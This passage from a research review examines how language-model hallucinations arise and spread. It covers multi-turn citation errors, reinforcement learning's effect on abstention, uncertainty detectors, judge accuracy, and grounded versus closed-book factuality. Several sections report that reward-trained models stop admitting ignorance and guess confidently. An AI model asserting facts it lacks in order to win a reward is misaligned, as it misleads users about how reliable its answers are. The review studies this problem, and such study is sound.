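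Thinking did solve the problem in this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text, or that earlier turns may have influenced the models less because their previous reasoning was no longer in the context. The second explanation has some support, because the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, and models without thinking also improved when they could see only the most recent turns. Asking models to check their previous total did not fully solve the problem.

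*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) distinguishes especially clearly between how an error starts and how it spreads. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records and numbered each one. With no intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When irrelevant text was placed before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier numbers, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

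In both studies, the prompt supplied all the information the model needed. A thinking model could look up every number again and recalculate the total, and Serval's reminder gave the right answer. A model answering closed-book has no similar help if it never learned the fact. These experiments therefore provide evidence about how errors spread in source-grounded tasks and in long series of actions, but very little about how often one false fact from memory leads to another.

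### A false date at the start of a biography

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested how errors spread in closed-book answers. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google. About 94.5% of claims were supported in 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in 500-word ones. We would expect this drop if errors accumulated, but the researchers found a better explanation.

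Researchers made the opening sentence false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, then had the model write the rest. The table shows the percentage of supported claims.

| Opening sentence | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 97.1 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Made false | 83.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |

The false opening had almost no effect on what followed. A 200-word account of a person's career was also about equally accurate whether it followed a short or a long section on another topic.

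GPT-4o was less accurate when it had to write more about one topic. In one comparison, it wrote either 400 words on a person's early life and 400 on their career in separate responses, or 200 words on each in a single response. Accuracy was 86.0% with 400 words per topic and 88.3% with 200. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion, meaning that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to add less reliable ones.

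Their data also allow a rough estimate of how many errors spread. Let a be the probability that a claim is false when the previous claim was true, and b the probability that it is false when the previous claim was false. If each claim depends only on the one before, the overall share of false claims is

a / [1 − (b − a)]

Under the same assumption, b − a equals the correlation between neighboring errors, which Zhao and colleagues measured at around 0.1. If 9.5% of claims are false, a is then about 8.6%, so preventing errors from spreading would remove only about one in ten errors. The true share may be lower, since neighboring claims often concern the same obscure subject, which could make both false. If b − a were 0.9, as it might be when a model generates a justification for a wrong "yes", spreading would multiply the number of errors by ten.

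A wrong birthday, however, is a fairly harmless first error because little else in a biography depends on it. If the first sentence called an actor a physicist, the model would probably invent discoveries to match. Whether an error leads to others seems to depend on how many later claims have to agree with it.

### Hallucinations over a conversation

Errors have more chances to spread in a conversation, where the model sees all of its previous answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

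The model must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming. A judging program picks out individual claims, searches for the cited works and reads their full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or if the cited work does not fully support the claim. The program agreed with human annotators on 97% of judgments about citations and 88% of those about content. In programming, a whole answer fails if it tries to install, import or call something that does not exist. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for some of the models, all released in 2025.

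| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
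| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 74.6 |

A true claim fails if its citation has the wrong year or supports only part of it, so these rates don't measure how often claims are false. On research questions, web search reduced the share of claims with a bad citation from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. But even with search, 30% of Claude's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2's went beyond the work they cited. Some of these are failures of context faithfulness, while others concern papers that the models had found but could not open.

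In law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more frequent from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues think the models were conditioning on their own earlier mistakes, because the same wrong references often came back. On research questions, between 3.7% (DeepSeek-Reasoner) and 20.5% (GPT-5.2) of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later. In programming, hallucinations became less frequent. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

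The reversal in programming weakens the case that errors spread, because it shows that a change in the questions can outweigh any effect of earlier mistakes. Follow-up questions about law or medicine may simply ask for more obscure details, as in facts exhaustion. The repeated references are better evidence, but at least four out of five wrong references were not repeated. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, Fan and colleagues did not edit the models' earlier answers, so we cannot tell how much of the rise the earlier errors caused. Thinking lowered the share of repeated references for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but raised it for GPT-5, from 5% to 9%.

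In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found errors that didn't result from an earlier mistake. Models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers, but tended to guess about real but little-known ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains some trace of a real item, which is enough to encourage a guess but not to produce a correct answer.

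### Reinforcement learning as a test of exposure bias

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more probable. Like minimum risk training, this removes the mismatch behind exposure bias, because the model learns from text that includes its own mistakes. If exposure bias caused most closed-book errors, reinforcement learning should reduce them whatever the details of the reward.

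Reinforcement finetuning often makes models less likely to admit that they don't know an answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Afterwards, the models rarely declined questions that have no answer. On factual ones, such as where all aliens are located, they abstained between 1% and 16% of the time. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" for these, the models abstained on 35% to 99% of the factual questions, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 5 percentage points on four of the five tests, and by up to 10 on the fifth.

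Shi and colleagues changed both the problems and what was rewarded. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because only the reward differs. Its method samples a group of responses to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. One version gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If a group contains only false answers and abstentions, they all score the same, so the model doesn't learn from that group to prefer abstaining. The other version gives 0 for an abstention, so abstentions in the same group score above average and are favored.

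The table shows average results on four sets of questions, without any retrieved documents. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | False | Abstained | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
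| Reinforcement, −1 for abstaining | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement, 0 for abstaining | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Supervised training and the first kind of reinforcement learning both teach a model to always answer, but only supervised training uses teacher forcing. This kind of reinforcement learning led to fewer false answers than supervised training, by 8 percentage points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. The difference is the closest thing here to a measurement of exposure bias in closed-book answering, but it is probably too high, because supervised training also makes a model assert facts it hasn't learned. Changing only the reward for abstaining reduced false answers much more, by 58 points for Qwen and 43 for Llama.

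The first kind of reinforcement learning led to more false answers than no further training, mainly because the models stopped abstaining. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers hardly changed, going from 73% to 71% for Qwen and from 62% to 63% for Llama. The increase is therefore an effect of rewarding guesses, much like the effect of ordinary grading on developers' choices, and provides little evidence for or against exposure bias.

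When the prompt included retrieved documents, the same training raised the share of correct answers by 9 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama, compared with 6 and 5 without documents. Training a model on its own output seems to help more when the answer is available in the prompt.

Rewarding only the final answer can also leave false steps in the reasoning uncorrected. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes models trained this way whose fluent explanations contain subtle factual errors. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalized individual steps that lacked support. This lowered hallucination rates and maintained or increased the number of correct answers.

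Reinforcement learning may make errors less likely to lead to further errors while increasing the number of initial errors. The Qwen3 thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment had been trained with reinforcement learning, and their earlier errors did not make later ones more likely. But rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess when it lacks a fact.

Another limitation of training on a model's own output is that it can only strengthen responses the model already gives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, a reward for "I don't know" cut a small Qwen model's wrong answers to medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same approach failed on open-ended questions because the model so rarely said "I don't know" that the training had almost nothing to reward. Developers may first have to train such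 a model on written examples of abstention, which means using teacher forcing again.

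## Whether detectors, model rankings and training gains carry over

The causes of errors are hard to observe inside a model, but researchers can also compare results on source-grounded tasks and closed-book answering. If errors in the two settings mostly share causes, detectors, high model rankings and training gains should often carry over from one setting to the other.

### Uncertainty scores on four tasks

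Developers often treat a model's uncertainty as a warning that it is hallucinating. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 ways of measuring uncertainty. Some use token probabilities, some compare several sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, and others use attention weights or ask the model whether its answer is true.

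One of the four tasks, RAGTruth, gives models a source. They summarize a text, answer questions from it or turn data into prose, and human annotators have marked the passages the source doesn't support. The other three tasks are the HalluLens tests: short questions about Wikipedia, longer answers about Wikipedia topics, and questions about things that don't exist.

For each model and task, the researchers ranked the methods by how well they separated bad responses from good ones, as measured by AUROC. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. To calculate tau, take every pair of methods and check whether two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders,

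τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. For example, 46 methods form 1,035 pairs, so a tau of 0.11 means that about 574 pairs are in the same order in both rankings and about 461 are not.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different tasks | 0.09 to 0.13 | 55% to 57% |
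| Long Wikipedia answers, different models | 0.71 | 86% |
| Short Wikipedia questions, different models | 0.66 | 83% |
| RAGTruth, different models | 0.34 | 67% |
| Things that don't exist, different models | 0.30 | 65% |

A developer who picked the best method on one task would therefore learn almost nothing about which to use on another. But the figures for different tasks are averages, and half of the task pairs consist of two closed-book tests, so low average agreement doesn't prove that the presence of a source explains the difference. The rankings on RAGTruth also differed a good deal between models, so a method's success with documents depends on the model too.

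The evidence is clearer that uncertainty was a weaker signal when the model had a document. On the short Wikipedia questions, every family of methods did better than chance, and those based on token probabilities were among the best. On RAGTruth, most were close to chance. The best signal there for Llama 2 13B was the length of the response, with an AUROC of 0.75. A response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, and a long response has more room for one. The share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

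RAGTruth also separates responses that contradict the text from those that add unsupported information, much like the original distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in summaries. The methods ranked almost the same on both types, so this distinction seems to affect detectors much less than a change of task does.

All three models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, are small and date from 2023. Agnimo and colleagues had little choice, because these were the only small models with public weights whose responses the RAGTruth annotators had marked. Larger, newer models may express their uncertainty more consistently across tasks.

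Detectors can carry over between tasks that both supply a document, as Lookback Lens did between question answering and summarization. But a detector based on attention to the document can't help with a closed-book question.

### Checks that find a source afterwards

Methods for judging finished answers have carried over better. Summarization researchers often count a summary as faithful if the article entails it, meaning that the article implies what the summary says. A closed-book answer has no source article, so later methods split the answer into claims, as the LongWiki test does, retrieve passages for each claim, and report the share of claims that the passages support.

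FActScore (2023) made this approach popular for biographies, and SAFE (2024) replaced a fixed set of documents with Google Search. Both judge each claim much as in summarization, except that the source is retrieved after the model has answered. One method can therefore measure both problems. A summary that adds a wrong first name and a biography that invents one both contain an unsupported claim, whatever made the model write it.

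Splitting an answer into claims is hard. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* that a sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, while the smallest possible claims often lack the context needed to check them. For example, a checker can't verify "He moved there in 1921" without knowing who moved and where. Metaphors and analogies may not be checkable.

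A score based only on precision, the share of claims that are supported, also rewards saying very little. The LongWiki test therefore uses the harmonic mean of precision and the number of supported claims relative to a target, which Agnimo and colleagues set at 32. A response with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but reaches only a quarter of the target, so it scores 0.40. A response with 32 supported claims and eight unsupported ones scores 0.89. Someone who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer the short response.

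Copying can also produce a good faithfulness score. He and colleagues gave models a list of claims and asked for a text based on them. Joining the claims together produced a perfectly faithful text, but a judging model gave it 2.01 out of 5 for following the instructions, compared with 3.75 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The judges make many mistakes too, even when they have the right document. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges for FACTS Grounding, their test of long answers based on a supplied document, with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they reported imply the following counts for the two judges they chose.

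| Judge | Grounded responses accepted, out of 252 | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 | 71.6% |
| A judge that accepts everything | 252 | 0 | 78.8% |

Accepting every response would have been right more often than either judge, but would have caught no ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. Still, the judges' errors are frequent enough to distort the scores. If the error rates were the same for every model, a model with perfectly grounded responses would score about 78%, and one with no grounded responses would score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%. Either the judges rejected o3's responses more often than these rates suggest, or some of its responses were counted as failures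 for not answering the request.

Rankings can stay nearly the same when the judge changes. When Agnimo and colleagues used a different model to judge the LongWiki answers, they counted fewer hallucinations, but their comparison of uncertainty scores hardly changed.

Several public leaderboards now rank models using such judges. Vectara has tracked hallucination rates since 2023 with a detector called HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor leaderboard whose judge is a language model that draws on hallucinations marked by people. It covers summaries, question answering and descriptions of data. All of these tasks supply the model with its information, so a high rank is evidence of context faithfulness, not of accuracy from memory.

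### Whether the same models do well at both

In the FACTS tests, published in December 2025, the same 15 models took one test with documents (Grounding) and one without (Parametric). The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.33, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. Scores on one test therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in scores on the other.

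With only 15 models, this estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the data fit anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The interval also assumes that the models are independent, but all 15 come from four developers. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have opposite strengths, which shows that a model can be good at one and poor at the other, but not how common this is.

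Most of the correlation comes from Google's three Gemini models, and without them it falls to 0.08. These models may be good at both tasks, but a Gemini model was also one of the two judges for Grounding and the only judge for Parametric. Cheng and colleagues used two judges for Grounding because models tend to favor their own outputs. For Parametric, they report that a mixed panel of judges produced the same rankings.

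Abstention also complicates the comparison. GPT-5 mini answered only 16% of the Parametric questions correctly, partly because it declined 68% of them. It got half of the rest right. If we replace each model's Parametric score with its accuracy on the questions it attempted, the correlation with Grounding rises to 0.45, though the interval still includes zero. Some of the apparent difference between the two abilities therefore comes from how willing models are to guess.

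Model size probably matters most. The developers don't publish the sizes of these models, but three developers offer both a full version and a cheaper, presumably smaller one. The table also includes FACTS Search, a test in which all models answer difficult questions using the same search engine.

| Full version → cheaper version | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5 mini | 69.6 → 58.3 | 55.8 → 16.0 | 77.7 → 67.9 |
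| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2 → 69.9 | 63.2 → 30.7 | 63.9 → 60.0 |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4 Fast | 54.7 → 43.1 | 58.6 → 15.8 | 75.3 → 67.3 |

The cheaper versions lose 4 to 12 points with a document and 4 to 10 with a search engine, but 33 to 43 when answering from memory. We would expect this if the number of facts a model can store matters a lot for closed-book accuracy and much less for following a text. The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, since the Parametric test contains only questions that five open models had all failed. But it is hard to see how a cause common to both problems could produce such uneven losses.

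Larger models could also be less faithful to context, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that they generally favored memorized answers. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, expect this too, but their results are mixed. They tested Llama 3 on two sets of questions whose passages contradict well-known facts. The 70-billion-parameter version followed the passage less often than the 8-billion-parameter version on one set (54.5% compared with 58.2%) but more often on the other (65.0% compared with 45.2%).

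*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models on four kinds of error: incorrect knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and ignored instructions. The model rankings for each kind of error agreed only partly. Models with few knowledge errors also tended to reason well, but the link with following instructions was weaker.

### Training with documents and testing without them

Correlations across models reflect everything that differs between them, so a better test is to train one model on source-grounded tasks and measure how its closed-book answers change.

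Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PrismRAG* (unrelated to PRISM), did this with Llama 3.1 70B. Many of their 10,342 training examples pair a useful passage with a misleading copy, in which a language model has changed names, places or dates. Others teach the model to plan how it will use its documents before it answers. The average score on 12 tests with documents rose from 78.4 to 83.8, where the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of hallucinated ones.

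They then removed the documents. The table shows percentages before and after training.

| Closed-book test | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 20.0 → 14.0 | 35.9 → 22.0 | 44.1 → 64.0 | 64 → 61 |
| CRAG, without its documents | 58.7 → 55.3 | 25.7 → 22.1 | 15.6 → 22.6 | 30 → 29 |
| Films (IMDb) | 44.8 → 40.7 | 21.0 → 11.7 | 34.2 → 47.7 | 32 → 22 |
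| General knowledge (DBpedia) | 52.0 → 41.0 | 26.0 → 16.0 | 22.0 → 43.0 | 33 → 28 |

When the model answered without documents, the method of Kachuee and colleagues reduced wrong answers, but correct answers also fell on all four tests. They take the drop in wrong answers as a sign of better factuality, but the model mainly became more cautious. Their prompt instructs it to apologize if the references don't contain the answer, and a closed-book question comes with no references at all.

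This caution was more selective on the film questions than on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, the model gave about 20 fewer answers per 100 questions, and 70% of the reduction was in wrong answers. Since 64% of its original answers were wrong, it did little better than withholding answers at random. On the film questions, 69% of the reduction was in wrong answers, although only 32% of the original answers were wrong, so the model withheld wrong answers much more often than chance would predict. Training on documents can evidently teach a model something about when to abstain, but it did not help this model recall more facts.

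It may even make a model forget some. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) changes ordinary instruction training by placing a relevant text before each answer and computing the loss only on the answer:

loss = −Σ log p(answer token | instruction, text, earlier answer tokens)

In ordinary training, the model has to answer from knowledge stored in its weights. With this method, it can lower its loss by using the text it is given instead. This raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 57.7 to 61.5 across 11 sets of questions with documents. The trained model attended more to the text and less to its own earlier words, which is the change to aim for if the errors come from relying too little on the source. But it also gradually forgot stored knowledge. When the researchers computed the loss on the text as well, the model recalled more from memory but used documents less well. They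 suggest keeping two models, one for prompts with a document and one for prompts without.

The benefits did carry over to images, a very different kind of source. The researchers built models that describe images on top of the trained language models, and these hallucinated less about the images than models built in the usual way. Si and colleagues found something similar with text. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 short questions with passages, some of them deliberately false, and the resulting models were also more faithful when summarizing and simplifying texts. Training a model to use a source seems to transfer well from one source to another.

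### When faithful writing makes an answer truer

He and colleagues argue that better use of supplied information can also reduce false statements about the world. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write from a list of claims without adding any. After ordinary fine-tuning, they removed claims at random and had the model write again from the shorter list. They then trained it to prefer whichever of the two texts matched the list in the prompt. On tasks that require every claim and no others, the model's score rose from 69.1 to 91.0, slightly above GPT-4o's 90.5, but only 28% of its texts were perfect.

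The test for truth used questions that asked for people of a certain occupation born in a certain place, with no documents supplied. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, drafted an answer, checked each claim by answering questions about it several times, and kept only the claims that passed this check. A smaller model then wrote the final answer from those claims.

| Who wrote the final answer | Claims that were true (%) |
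|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without any claims | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the checked claims | 65.9 |
| The same model after training | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with the checked claims | 84.7 |

Training added 20 points, but the checked claims, which came from a much larger model, added 46. The trained model didn't have to recall facts such as birthplaces; it only had to use a good list of claims without adding errors. The experiment strongly supports combining a faithful model with a reliable source of facts, but it gives no reason to think that the faithful model would be more accurate alone.

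The same training can make a model more likely to write false statements. In one test, the claims and instructions gave a famous person someone else's biography, such as making Oscar Wilde the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. Greater faithfulness to the context therefore meant lower factual accuracy about the world. The untrained model scored 23.7 for keeping to the claims, and the trained model scored 81.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 because it consistently declined to write the falsehoods.

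Other kinds of training can also increase errors. Wu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. Its error rate fell from 95.0% to 89.1% on mathematics, but rose from 43.2% to 67.0% on questions about things it might have learned incorrectly and from 12.0% to 29.6% on questions about things it was unlikely to have learned. They describe this as a tradeoff between abilities, but the model also ignored instructions far more often (61.9%, up from 35.3%), so the narrow training may have damaged it in general. Ordinary instruction training lowered the three error rates that the mathematical training raised, and left the mathematics rate almost unchanged.

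### The same remedy in grids, chess and terminals

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) ask in *HalluWorld* whether a remedy that reduces hallucinations in one setting also reduces them in others. They apply their common definition to three small worlds in which a program has access to every fact: rooms on a grid, chess positions, and records of software work in a computer terminal. All three worlds are source-grounded, because the prompt supplies the information needed to judge the answer to every question.

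The main remedy tested was letting a model think before it answers. The table shows how this changed the percentage of wrong answers for two models.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: reading what is in view | 2.8 → 1.1 | 3.7 → 1.7 |
| Grid: predicting what an action will cause | 19.7 → 24.0 | 20.1 → 25.2 |
| Chess: all questions | 39.7 → 19.8 | 33.3 → 24.7 |

Thinking helped both models read the grid and halved Sonnet's errors in chess, but made both worse at predicting events such as the spread of a flood. Liu and colleagues suspect that reasoning at length about the future gives a model more chances to invent plausible steps. In the terminal, Sonnet's accuracy rose steadily with more thinking, from 79.2% to 86.2%.

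Extra information didn't always help either. In one grid task, Opus 4.6 without thinking made more errors when a notice in the room accurately described the rules (42.0%) than when there was no notice (28.4%).

Even the ability to recognize a missing answer did not carry over from one world to another. On questions that tested whether it knew the limits of its evidence, GPT-5.5 was wrong only 0.1% of the time in the grid but 23.1% of the time in the terminal, its highest error rate for any kind of question there. A terminal record can run to 60,000 characters, and confirming that something is absent is much harder in a text that long than in a small room. The researchers also made the terminal questions harder by keeping only those that a language model had rated as difficult.
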